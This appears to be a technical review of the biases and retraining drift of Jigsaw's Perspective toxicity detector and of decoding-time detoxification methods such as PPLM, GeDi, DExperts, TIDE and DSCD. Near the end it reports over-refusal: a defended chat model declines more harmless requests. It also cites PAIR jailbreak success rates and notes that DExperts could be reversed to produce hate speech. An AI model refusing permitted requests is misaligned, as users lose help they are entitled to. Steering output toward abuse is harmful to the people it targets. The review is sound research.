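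The tests on the original human labels are more reliable, and they largely confirm *HateBench*. Perspective's F1 was 0.819, compared with 0.821 in *HateBench*, and TweetHate was again the best detector. Perspective's gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 text appears wider, with scores of 0.933 and 0.613, probably because Becker and colleagues left the harmless text out of the average here. Calculating the F1 for hate speech alone from *HateBench*'s own figures gives almost exactly the same scores.

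They also had to work out the thresholds from the released scores, because Shen and colleagues hadn't published them. The choice of threshold matters more for Perspective, whose F1 had a distinct peak, than for TweetHate, whose F1 stayed nearly level over a wide range.

Becker and colleagues chose a threshold for Perspective that maximised F1. At that threshold, it correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people as hateful and wrongly flagged 508. False alarms across the detectors included a text that began "Gay people are awesome, and I wouldn't want to be straight." The problem did not appear when they rechecked the original study's results, and they attributed it to their own thresholds, suggesting that a threshold that works well on average can work very badly for one group.

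### Identity terms

Jigsaw's own researchers had described this kind of error almost a decade earlier. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, reported that early classifiers gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". The classifiers had learned from 127,820 comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, where the word "gay" occurred in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In the team's test set, drawn from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that also holds for the training data, then

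$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{"gay"})=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58$$

A comment containing the word was thus about six times as likely to be toxic as an average comment. A classifier with too few harmless examples to learn from can succeed with the shortcut of treating the word itself as toxic.

To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, enough to bring the share of toxic examples for each word back to the average. They balanced short and long comments separately, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. For comparison, they trained another version with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, to check that any improvement didn't come simply from having more data.

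The classifiers were tested on 77,000 artificial sentences, made by putting identity terms into templates. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless whatever the term, and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. The AUC on these sentences was 0.952 for the original classifier, 0.946 for the one trained with the random passages and 0.960 for the one trained with the targeted passages. On ordinary comments, the targeted passages made almost no difference (the AUC was 0.960 without them and 0.959 with them).

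AUC is a poor measure of this bias, so these small differences don't show that the bias is small. Dixon and colleagues illustrate this with an invented detector that inflates the score of any comment about short people. The detector still ranks toxic comments about short people above harmless ones about them, so the AUC within that group is high, at 0.93. The bias appears only when comments are compared across groups, because the detector ranks harmless comments about short people above toxic comments about others, which lowers the overall AUC to 0.79. Perspective's AUC of 0.97, which Gehman and colleagues cited, therefore doesn't rule out serious bias against particular groups.

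A more direct measure compares false alarms. Let $\text{FPR}$ be the share of all harmless sentences that the detector flags, and $\text{FPR}_t$ the share among harmless sentences with the term $t$. The false positive equality difference is

$$\sum_{t}\left|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\right|$$

If a detector flags 5% of harmless sentences overall but 30% of those with the word "gay", that word adds the difference, 0.25, to the sum. The sum is zero if the rate for every term matches the overall rate.

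Template sentences are much simpler than real comments. Borkan and colleagues later provided a large test set of real online comments in which crowd-workers had marked references to identity groups, along with measures of bias that don't require a threshold. Jigsaw also ran a public competition on this bias. But Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective still flagged too much text by and about LGBTQ people. Perspective also performed poorly on samples about gay people in *HateBench*, which is consistent with those studies.

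### African-American English

Bias can also arise without any mention of a group. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied African-American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Some words are harmless in the dialect but offensive in general American English. Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in the dialect, a score of 95%.

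Sap and colleagues traced the problem to the labels. They used an existing program to estimate the dialect of tweets in two popular training collections, and found that crud-workers had more often labelled tweets in African-American English as offensive or abusive (correlations of 0.42 and 0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection, and both classifiers reproduced this pattern. The first wrongly labelled 46.3% of inoffensive tweets in African-American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with White speakers. The second wrongly labelled 26.0% and 4.5%, respectively, as abusive.

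The team also ran the classifiers on ordinary tweets, because those in the training collections may have been unusual. One collection had been gathered by searching for terms from a database of hate speech. In the ordinary tweets, those in African-American English were again about twice as likely as others to be labelled offensive or abusive. In a separate sample where users had reported their own race, tweets by Black users were 1.5 times as likely to be labelled offensive. Comparing the dialects this way assumes that the average tweet is equally toxic in both, which the team acknowledges it couldn't verify.

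The evidence of bias in Perspective itself is weaker. Its toxicity scores correlated with African-American English at 0.31 and 0.45 in the two training collections, but at only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. Their correlation with Black authorship in the sample with self-reported race was 0.04. The last two correlations are statistically significant but very small. The bias may mostly affect tweets that contain particular words, such as the one in the example, and have little effect on the many tweets without them.

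Sap and colleagues tested whether different instructions changed how raters labeled 1,351 tweets. When raters saw only the text, 42.5% of ratings for tweets in African-American English described them as offensive to someone. The figure fell to 33.1% when raters also saw the dialect, and to 30.1% when they saw the author's probable race. The instructions for these two groups also explained that some words are usually less toxic when minority speakers use them, so part of the drop may come from raters following the instructions. Sap and colleagues add that some raters may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. About three-quarters of the raters were White.

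Perspective's errors differ between languages too. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. They argue that outsiders can measure such disparities but can't explain them. Jigsaw didn't publish who its raters were, so outsiders can't tell whether a bias came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the texts they rated.

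### Retraining without notice

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, partly to correct biases like these, which changed the scores of existing texts. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on RealToxicityPrompts, whose prompts Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored them in February 2023, the number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports a net drop of 49%, although these counts give 46%. Around 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed the other way.

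The full sentences shifted even more. Each quarter of the score range originally held 25,000 of them, but by 2023 the top quarter held 5,228 and the bottom quarter 48,600. Nobody compared the new scores with human labels, so they may well have been more accurate than the old ones. But toxicity figures from 2020 and 2023 are on different scales.

Many studies unknowingly mixed the two scales by scoring new continuations with the current detector while keeping the published division into toxic and non-toxic prompts. Rescoring only the continuations from GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3 and CTRL made the models look less toxic than in the original results. Rescoring the prompts as well raised the figures again, especially for toxic prompts. This is expected because the prompts that changed groups were less toxic than the rest of the toxic group but more toxic than the typical non-toxic prompt. Moving them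 can raise the average in both groups even if the continuations stay the same.

The same problem affected rankings. HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford, gave 37 models 1,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and recorded the share of toxic continuations. It added models over several months and kept the old scores. Rescoring all the continuations in April 2023 changed the results of 13 models and the rank of 24. Because many models had similar scores, OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd when its toxic share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. The models at the top of the ranking hardly moved, and those that HELM had added most recently kept the same scores.

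Researchers studying detoxification often copied the results of older methods from earlier papers, which made their comparisons vulnerable to changes in Perspective. One method had an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% when its developers published it in late 2022, and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text a few months later. A newer method could appear to beat an older one only because it was scored with a later version of Perspective. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to publish their models' output with the date of scoring, and to rescore every text in a comparison at the same time. They also found that Jigsaw didn't post every update to its announcement list.

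Perspective had another undocumented limit, on the length of text. According to a study that Hartmann and colleagues cite, it scored only the first 501 characters. This would rarely matter for the 20-token continuations in Gehman and colleagues' tests, but in the multilingual tests by Jain and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo's continuations averaged 524 characters. Unless the researchers split the longer ones, Perspective would have missed any abuse past the limit.

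### Labelling, filtering and grading with one tool

Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, and argue that its errors did more damage because researchers used it at several stages of the same work. Researchers used it to label examples for training new classifiers and detoxification methods. Developers at Google, among others, used it to remove toxic text from training data. Researchers then used it to grade the resulting models. Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. If a tool makes the same error when selecting the training data and when grading the model, the grade won't reveal the error.

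Suppose 2% of a model's answers are openly abusive and another 1% are politely demeaning. The detector flags the open abuse, misses the demeaning answers, and wrongly flags a further 1% that merely mention gay people. The measured toxicity is 3%, which is correct only because the two errors cancel out. If the developer then filters the training data with the same detector, and the new model never writes anything the detector would flag, its measured toxicity is zero. But 1% of its answers are still demeaning, and the harmless mentions of gay people have disappeared along with the open abuse.

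How often this circularity occurred, and how much it distorted published results, is unknown. Hartmann and colleagues say in their position paper that their evidence for it is qualitative. Their review does show that it occurred, including in detoxification methods that were trained on Perspective's labels and then scored with Perspective. Separate human ratings can avoid the problem, as can a second detector that wasn't trained on the first one's labels or on similar data. The replication of *HateBench* has a related weakness, because an OpenAI model labeled the data used to test OpenAI's own classifier.

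Another mistake was to use Perspective to measure things it wasn't meant to measure. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility was at most 0.33 at any threshold. Perspective detected incivility poorly in these tweets, but that doesn't show that it failed to measure toxicity.

### The case for Perspective, and its closure

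Despite its faults, Perspective often did better than the alternatives. *HateDay* (2024) tested detectors on tweets sampled to represent one day on Twitter, in several languages and countries. All of them did much worse on these tweets than on the data sets researchers normally use. The study measured average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. Averaged over languages, countries and data sets, Perspective scored 44.3%, the best open-source hate speech model 41.1%, and Aya23 8B, a general language model prompted to do the task, 32.4%. Perspective beat the open-source hate speech models in every language except German, even though Jigsaw built it to detect toxicity, not hate speech. By country, it did better in the United States and India but worse in Nigeria.

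Perspective was also free, and Jigsaw published more about it than most companies do about commercial detectors, including descriptions of its architecture, part of its training data and its own tests for bias. Hartmann and colleagues admit that this openness affects their criticism. No comparable evidence exists about its closed competitors, so Perspective's long list of known faults doesn't mean that it was worse than they are.

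Jigsaw is closing Perspective at the end of 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it won't help users move to another service. Once Perspective is offline, nobody will be able to repeat a measurement made with it or score a new model on the same scale. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets, so researchers will still be able to compare another detector's scores with Perspective's on the same texts. They have also asked Jigsaw to release Perspective's models.

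Switching to another detector won't necessarily remove the old biases. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative according to Hartmann and colleagues, was trained on the data sets that Jigsaw released for its public competitions. According to its documentation, it rates profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intention, the same error that inflated Perspective's count of hate speech in GPT-4's answers.

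## Experiments that steer a model while it writes

Detoxification means making a model's output less toxic by any method. Some methods leave the model's weights unchanged and intervene each time it picks a token. A developer can add such a method to a finished model, adjust its strength or switch it off again. Most of them change the model's logits, the raw scores that it computes for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

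$$P(v)=\frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its probability relative to every other token by $e$, or about 2.7. Setting the logit to minus infinity makes the token's probability zero.

### Blocked and discouraged words

The simplest method is a blocklist. Gehman and colleagues tried one on GPT-2, using a public list of profanity and slurs. GPT-2 often builds a word from several tokens, so their filter set a token's logit to minus infinity whenever that token would complete a listed word. The toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25) fell only from 0.48 to 0.43 on non-toxic prompts and from 0.88 to 0.81 on toxic ones. Evidently, GPT-2 could still produce toxic text in many ways without the listed words.

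Blocklists also ignore context. For example, banning "kill" would stop a model from writing about killing cancer cells (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026, *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*).

Gehman and colleagues also tried vocabulary shifting, which discourages words instead of banning them. It adds a fixed amount to each token's logit:

$$\tilde{z}=z+\beta W t$$

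Here $W$ holds two numbers for each token, one for its association with toxic text and one for its association with non-toxic text. The vector $t$ selects the non-toxic column, and $\beta$, which the team set to 3, controls the strength of the adjustment. They learned $W$ from web documents with very high or very low Perspective scores and left GPT-2 itself unchanged. The toxicity probability fell to 0.39 on non-toxic prompts and 0.80 on toxic ones, slightly better than with the word filter. The method has a similar weakness to the filter, because it adjusts each token the same way in every sentence. A word that is common in abuse therefore becomes less likely in a medical article too.

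### PPLM

To take context into account, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, combined GPT-2 with a classifier that reads the text as GPT-2 writes it. Their method, PPLM, aims to sample text $x$ that has a desired attribute $a$, such as being non-toxic:

$$p(x\mid a)\propto p(x)\,p(a\mid x)$$

The language model supplies $p(x)$ and the classifier supplies $p(a\mid x)$. The classifier can be very small because it works on GPT-2's internal vectors, which already contain a lot of information about the text. Dathathri and colleagues used a single-layer classifier with about 1,000 parameters per attribute and a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters.

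As a model like GPT-2 writes, it stores vectors called keys and values for each token so far, at every layer, and uses them to compute the next token. PPLM leaves the words alone and changes these stored vectors, $H_t$. It starts with a change $\Delta H_t$ of zero and asks the classifier how likely the text is to have the attribute. It then computes the gradient $G$ of the logarithm of that probability, which points in the direction where a small change to the vectors would raise it fastest, and takes a step that way:

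$$\Delta H_t^{\text{new}}=\Delta H_t^{\text{old}}+\alpha\,\frac{G}{\lVert G\rVert^{\gamma}}$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\gamma$ controls how much the method evens out large and small gradients. After three to ten steps, the model recomputes its logits from the altered vectors and samples a token. The procedure then repeats for the next token.

If nothing held it back, PPLM would soon produce text that satisfied the classifier but made no sense to a reader. Dathathri and colleagues therefore added a penalty to each step for moving the next-token probabilities away from those of the unmodified model. They also mixed the altered probabilities $\tilde{p}$ with the original ones $p$ before sampling:

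$$p_{\text{final}}\propto\tilde{p}^{\,g}\,p^{\,1-g}$$

Values of $g$ between 0.8 and 0.95 worked well. A value of 0 would restore the original model.

In Gehman and colleagues' tests, PPLM had the lowest toxicity of the three decoding methods by a wide margin. Its toxicity probability was 0.17 on non-toxic prompts and 0.49 on toxic ones. But they sampled only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, instead of 25, which gave it fewer chances to produce a toxic one and lowered its expected maximum toxicity as well. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, the toxicity probability over 25 attempts would be

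$$1-(1-0.17)^{25/10}\approx 0.37$$

Some prompts are riskier than others, so many of the extra toxic continuations would come from prompts that had already produced one. The figure for 25 attempts would therefore lie between 0.17 and 0.37. This is still below GPT-2's 0.48, but the advantage could be much smaller than it looks.

Two other differences complicate the comparison. The team ran PPLM on a larger version of GPT-2, which probably mattered little because they found the two versions about equally toxic. They also let PPLM choose only among the ten most likely tokens at each step, while the other methods used nucleus sampling. This restriction may have lowered toxicity by itself.

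The experiment used fewer samples for PPLM because it took 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2. Producing 25 continuations for each of the 100,000 prompts, one at a time, would have taken more than 400 days.

### GeDi

GeDi, which Krause and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no gradients while the model writes. It uses a second language model, trained on labelled text, that can imitate either toxic or non-toxic writing depending on a label at the start. This model gives every token one probability under the toxic label and another under the non-toxic label. Bayes' rule converts them into the probability that the text belongs to class $c$. In its basic form,

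$$P_\theta(c\mid x_{1:t})=\frac{P(c)\prod_{j=1}^{t}P_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j},c)}{\sum_{c'}P(c')\prod_{j=1}^{t}P_\theta(x_j\mid x_{<j},c')}$$

GeDi then multiplies the main model's probability for each candidate token by the probability that the text would be non-toxic with that token added, raised to a power $\omega$ that sets the strength:

$$\tilde{P}(x_t\mid x_{<t})\propto P(x_t\mid x_{<t})\,P_\theta(\text{non-toxic}\mid x_{1:t})^{\omega}$$

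Suppose the text so far is equally likely to be toxic or non-toxic. The second model gives the word "idiot" a probability of 0.09 under the toxic label and 0.01 under the non-toxic one. If "idiot" comes next, the probability that the text is non-toxic falls to $0.01/(0.01+0.09)=0.1$. A neutral word, equally likely under both labels, would leave it at 0.5. Relative to the neutral word, "idiot" therefore becomes five times less likely with $\omega=1$ and 25 times less likely with $\omega=2$.

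GeDi's second model scores all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens as candidates for the next token in one pass per label. An ordinary classifier would have to be run separately on the text with each candidate added.

### DExperts

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, left out the classification step and combined the logits of three language models directly. The base model is the one they wanted to detoxify. The expert is a model trained further on non-toxic comments, and the anti-expert is one trained further on toxic comments. At each step, DExperts adds a multiple of the difference between the expert's logits $z^+$ and the anti-expert's logits $z^-$ to the base model's logits:

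$$\tilde{P}(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\text{softmax}\big(z_t+\alpha(z_t^+-z_t^-)\big)$$

This is the same as multiplying each token's original probability by $(P^+/P^-)^\alpha$ and rescaling. The multiplier raises a token's weight if the expert gives it a higher probability than the anti-expert does.

Suppose three tokens have equal base logits, so each has a probability of 33%. The differences between expert and anti-expert are 0.5, 0 and $-1$. With a multiplier of 2, DExperts adds 1, 0 and $-2$ to the logits, which gives the third token a probability of

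$$\frac{e^{-2}}{e^{1}+e^{0}+e^{-2}}=\frac{0.135}{3.854}\approx 0.035$$

The third token falls from 33% to about 3.5%, and the first rises to 71%. The second falls to 26% because the first gains so much, even though the expert and anti-expert score the second equally. Unlike a blocklist, DExperts leaves the third token possible. If the model sampled from these probabilities 25 times, it would have about a 59% chance of picking that token at least once.

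For the expert and anti-expert, Liu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 on comments that people had labelled for one of Jigsaw's public competitions. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of its raters had marked it as toxic, and as non-toxic if none had. This gave them about 160,000 toxic and 1.4 million non-toxic comments. They used comments for both models because each learns the general style of online comments as well as the presence or absence of abuse, and subtracting one from the other removes much of that shared style.

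The expert and anti-expert could still raise the probability of an odd token that the base model would never use. To prevent this, Liu and colleagues first selected the base model's most likely tokens by nucleus sampling and applied the adjustment only to those.

The method needs only the base model's output probabilities, so Liu and colleagues could also apply it to a version of GPT-3 that ran on OpenAI's servers. OpenAI revealed only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, but the method still reduced the toxicity probability from 0.515 to 0.111. A negative multiplier would steer a model towards abuse instead, and they acknowledge that people could use the technique to produce hate speech.

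### Self-debiasing

Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) proposed a method that needs no second model. At each step, the language model processes the text $x$ twice, once as it is and once after an added sentence that announces rude or disrespectful language. If a token becomes likelier after the announcement, the model presumably associates it with rude text. With $s(x)$ for the text with the added sentence, the difference is

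$$\Delta(w)=p(w\mid x)-p(w\mid s(x))$$

Self-debiasing leaves a token's weight alone if $\Delta$ is zero or positive and reduces it if $\Delta$ is negative:

$$\tilde{p}(w\mid x)\propto p(w\mid x)\cdot\begin{cases}1 & \text{if }\Delta(w)\ge 0\\ e^{\lambda\Delta(w)} & \text{if }\Delta(w)<0\end{cases}$$

With $\lambda=50$, a token whose probability rises from 5% to 10% after the announcement has a $\Delta$ of $-0.05$, so the method multiplies its probability by $e^{-2.5}$, or about 0.08. A token that rises from 0.1% to 0.4% has a $\Delta$ of only $-0.003$, so the method multiplies its probability by about 0.86, even though the announcement quadrupled it. The method therefore suppresses likely tokens much more strongly than rare ones. DExperts uses the ratio between the expert's and anti-expert's probabilities, so it would treat a fourfold difference the same way for likely and rare tokens.

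*Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) compares detoxification methods and lists self-debiasing as needing no retraining, gradients or trained helper model. However, someone has to write a suitable announcement by hand, and the result depends on which words the model has learned to associate with it.

### The cost in fluency

A model that wrote only "the the the" would have no toxicity at all, so researchers also check whether a detoxified model still writes normal text. They usually measure perplexity, which shows how badly a language model predicts a text of $n$ tokens:

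$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P(x_i\mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

A perplexity of 25 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large as the base model throughout and a larger version of GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of each method's output. They compared the methods on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt, except that they tested PPLM on only 1,000 prompts because it is slow.

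| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.527 | 0.520 | 25.5 |
| PPLM | 0.520 | 0.518 | 32.6 |
| GeDi | 0.363 | 0.217 | 60.0 |
| DExperts, large expert and anti-expert | 0.314 | 0.128 | 32.4 |
| DExperts, small expert and anti-expert | 0.302 | 0.118 | 38.2 |
| DExperts, anti-expert only | 0.352 | 0.191 | 52.0 |
| Non-toxic expert on its own | 0.485 | 0.464 | 40.6 |

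GeDi cut the toxicity probability by more than half, but its perplexity was more than double that of plain GPT-2. DExperts had lower toxicity than GeDi and a much smaller increase in perplexity.

The last two rows help explain why. The non-toxic expert was only slightly less toxic than GPT-2 when it wrote the text itself, so training on polite examples alone did little to reduce toxicity. Using the anti-expert without the expert reduced toxicity considerably, but the text was less fluent and more repetitive. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a poorer contrast between the two models. Without the expert, subtracting the anti-expert probably also removes harmless features of the comments it was trained on.

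DExperts also needed little training data. It reached roughly GeDi's level of toxicity with an expert and anti-expert trained on 40,960 tokens each, or about 650 comments. Training took about three minutes on one graphics processor.

PPLM barely reduced toxicity here, though it had been the best decoding method in Gehman and colleagues' tests. The different number of samples can't fully explain this, since it could have raised PPLM's earlier figure to 0.37 at most. Liu and colleagues also used nucleus sampling with PPLM and had to retrain its classifier for the larger model. Either change could have weakened PPLM's effect, but nobody seems to have tested them separately. PPLM's low score from 2020 is therefore weak evidence that it works well in general.

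Because Perspective makes mistakes, Liu and colleagues also asked people to compare pairs of continuations for 120 of the prompts. The raters picked DExperts as less toxic 10% more often than they picked GPT-2, and found the two equally fluent. The gap may look small next to the drop in toxicity probability because the raters saw individual continuations, most of which were harmless even from GPT-2, instead of the worst of 25. The human ratings also help check for circular evaluation, since Jigsaw supplied both the labelled comments used to train the expert and anti-expert and the detector that scored the results.

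A few extreme outputs can distort average perplexity. When Liu and colleagues used the same methods to make text more positive, PPLM's average perplexity was 142, compared with 29 for plain GPT-2. They traced the high average to occasional continuations with extremely high perplexity, so most of PPLM's text may have been fairly normal.

Perplexity can also measure how well a model predicts text written by people. Gehman and colleagues ran this test on web text, and vocabulary shifting raised perplexity only from 18.0 to 19.0. This suggests that the model still handled ordinary English well, but the test doesn't measure the fluency of the model's own output. They published no such figure for PPLM or the word filter.

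### A replication from 2026

Surana and colleagues repeated the DExperts experiment on GPT-2 Small, a base model, in May 2026. They reduced the multiplier from 2 to 1.5 and added a repetition penalty because the text had become repetitive. In the three-token example, the lower multiplier would leave the third token at 6.7% instead of 3.5%.

With one continuation per prompt, 4.2% of plain GPT-2's continuations scored above 0.5 on Perspective, compared with none when DExperts was used. The GPT-2 figure is consistent with Gehman and colleagues' results for non-toxic prompts, which imply a rate of at least 2.6% per continuation.

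The paper describes this as a 100% safety rate, but it doesn't state how many prompts it used. Liu and colleagues reported a toxicity probability of 0.118 for the small version, which implies that at least 0.5% of continuations were toxic. At that rate, a sample of 300 continuations would contain no toxic ones about 22% of the time. Surana and colleagues' result confirms that DExperts makes toxic text much rarer in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that the method eliminates it. They also report no perplexity, so their claim that quality remained acceptable has little support.

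Surana and colleagues then tried DExperts on prompts from ToxiGen, whose statements mostly avoid slurs. This time, 1.5% of the continuations scored as toxic. They conclude that DExperts is less effective against implicit hate speech, probably because its anti-expert was trained on openly abusive comments. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't run plain GPT-2 on these prompts, so we can't tell how much toxicity DExperts removed. The true share of hateful continuations could also be higher than 1.5%, since Perspective often misses hate speech without slurs.

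DExperts increased the time per continuation from 0.2 to 2.0 seconds. Running three models of the same size should take roughly three times as long, so much of the tenfold slowdown probably came from the team's implementation. On ToxiGen prompts the time rose to 3.2 seconds. Longer continuations could account for most of that increase, because the team allowed 30 tokens for ToxiGen instead of 20, which alone would raise 2.0 seconds to about 3.0. Surana and colleagues suggest that DExperts worked harder on difficult prompts and still failed more often, which they call a double penalty. Length is a simpler explanation, since DExperts performs the same calculation for every token whatever the text is about.

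### Newer methods for base models

Saglam and Kalogerias's own method, TIDE, changes the embeddings of the prompt, the vectors that represent its tokens when they enter the model. It needs neither the model's logits nor a gradient from the toxicity detector. If $X$ stands for the embeddings and $\Phi(X)$ for the toxicity score of the resulting continuation, TIDE adds small random changes $U_i$ to the embeddings, produces a continuation for each and measures how the scores change:

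$$g=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\Phi(X+\mu U_i)-\Phi(X)}{\mu}\,U_i$$

$\mu$ sets the size of the random changes. The average $g$ estimates the direction in which toxicity rises, so TIDE moves the embeddings the opposite way. It repeats this until the continuation scores below 0.5. The altered embeddings stay so close to the originals that converting them back into tokens gives the same prompt.

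The study tested four base models: GPT-2 Large, Gemma 2 2B, Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. For GPT-2, it also compared TIDE with several older methods on 1,199 especially difficult prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. Each method produced three continuations per prompt at a temperature of 0.1, so the model chose its most likely token nearly every time. RAD, one of the other methods, raises the logits of tokens that a trained reward model prefers, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

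| Method on GPT-2 Large | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.591 | 0.639 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 0.527 | 0.562 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 0.297 | 0.250 | 7.5 |
| RAD, $\beta=50$ | 0.209 | 0.120 | 5.5 |
| RAD, $\beta=100$ | 0.134 | 0.046 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.156 | 0.003 | 5.5 |

Perplexity is much lower here than in Liu and colleagues' results. The low temperature explains part of the difference, because text made of the most likely tokens is easy to predict. But plain GPT-2 Large had a perplexity of just 7.7 even at a temperature of 1.0, so perplexities from the two studies shouldn't be compared directly. The low temperature may also explain why DExperts did so poorly. DExperts can choose only among tokens that are already likely under the base model, and at a low temperature there may be just one. Saglam and Kalogerias found a similar problem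 with SASA, another decoding method, which did almost nothing for GPT-2 at a temperature of 0.1 but cut the toxicity probability roughly in half at 1.0. The ranking of these methods therefore depends partly on temperature.

TIDE's toxicity probability of 0.003 is less impressive than it looks, because TIDE uses Perspective to steer the text and stops only when the score falls below 0.5, and the study then used Perspective to count scores above 0.5. Saglam and Kalogerias also scored the same text with Detoxify, which TIDE had not used. TIDE's expected maximum toxicity on GPT-2 was 0.114, against 0.121 for RAD at similar perplexity. On Llama the figures were 0.123 and 0.127. TIDE had a clearer lead on Gemma (0.112 against 0.145) and Qwen (0.091 against 0.237). TIDE is probably an improvement on RAD, but a small one on GPT-2 and Llama.

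TIDE is also slower, averaging 9.0 seconds per prompt on Llama compared with 1.0 for RAD. But it requires no training and works with any detector that gives a numerical score, so it can still be used if Perspective is no longer available.

Lowering toxicity with RAD can raise perplexity sharply when $\beta$ is high. On AttaQ, a set of questions designed to draw out harmful answers, Llama 3.1 8B without RAD had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.222 and a perplexity of 3.1. At $\beta=100$, RAD roughly halved toxicity to 0.113 and raised perplexity only to 3.9. At $\beta=500$, toxicity fell to 0.045, but perplexity rose to 19.9.

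### Fine-tuned and chat models

Tian, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Detoxification of Large Language Models through Output-layer Fusion with a Calibration Model*, tested four models that other developers had made by training Llama 2 7B further, including a chat model without refusal training and models for medicine and finance. They trained a small calibration model on about 262,000 safety examples and mixed its final internal vector $h_T$ into that of the main model, $h_B$:

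$$h=\alpha A h_T+(1-\alpha)h_B$$

The matrix $A$ translates between the two models' vectors, and $\alpha$ was 0.1. On the 1,199 difficult prompts that Saglam and Kalogerias used, the uncensored chat model's toxicity score fell only from 41.59 to 41.07, and its perplexity barely changed. The finance model's score fell the most, from 41.87 to 38.59, and the medical model's hardly changed.

Tian and colleagues argue that the output improved more than the scores suggest. In both examples they give, the detoxified model continued the text with "up the upcoming re-election." This makes sense after the first prompt, about Clint Eastwood's opinion of Hollywood celebrities, but not after the second, which ends with "Hey, man". Unless one of the examples is a copying error, the model avoided an insult by writing nonsense, and the average perplexity did not reflect this.

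Methods for chat models often have a different goal, even when researchers call it detoxification. In *DSCD*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested mostly chat models and measured how often they gave safe answers to malicious requests. Their method resembles DExperts, but it compares layers of one model instead of separate models. A language model processes text through a stack of layers and normally computes its next-token probabilities only after the last one, but it can also compute them after earlier layers.

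DSCD first looks for a "toxic" layer, where the model's internal vectors differ most between a safe and an unsafe answer. It then finds a "safety" layer, whose next-token probabilities differ most from those of the toxic layer, and a "hallucination" layer, whose probabilities differ most from the final ones. With $q_T$, $q_S$ and $q_H$ for the probabilities at these layers and $q_E$ for the final ones, each sufficiently likely token gets the score

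$$\log\frac{q_E(x_t)}{q_H(x_t)-q_S(x_t)+q_T(x_t)}$$

and a softmax turns the scores into new probabilities. A token does well if the final layer favours it more than the combination in the denominator does. Dong and colleagues also offer a faster version that uses the same toxic layer every time, so it doesn't need a safe and an unsafe answer for comparison.

With DSCD, the share of safe answers on SafeEdit, a collection of adversarial prompts, rose from 37% to 57% for Qwen2 7B Instruct and from 52% to 59% for Llama 2 7B Chat. The published percentages for Llama appear to come from different numbers of prompts with and without DSCD, so the Qwen result is better evidence. Fluency, measured from short word sequences instead of perplexity, fell slightly for both models.

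These results can't be compared with those for DExperts or TIDE, because Perspective doesn't measure whether an answer helps with a crime. The harm to users can also differ, because a chat model may stay fluent but start to decline harmless requests. Dong and colleagues compared DSCD with SafeDecoding, an earlier decoding method that relies on an outside model. PAIR, an automated jailbreak method, succeeded in 18% of its attacks on Llama 2 7B Chat without a defence, 10% with the faster version of DSCD and 4% with SafeDecoding. The model apparently answered 94% of ordinary requests from the AlpacaEval collection without a defence, 92% with DSCD and 78% with SafeDecoding.

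## Experiments that change the training data or the weights

Anyone with a copy of a model can switch off a method that only steers its output. Other researchers have instead changed what the model learns, either by training it further on selected text or by altering the corpus before training.

### Toxic text in GPT-2's training data

Gehman and colleagues used Perspective to score GPT-2's training corpus, about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to. About 340,000 pages (4.3%) scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, even though OpenAI had already excluded a list of sexually explicit and offensive forums. In an open replica that other researchers had assembled from Reddit links, 2.1% of the pages were toxic.

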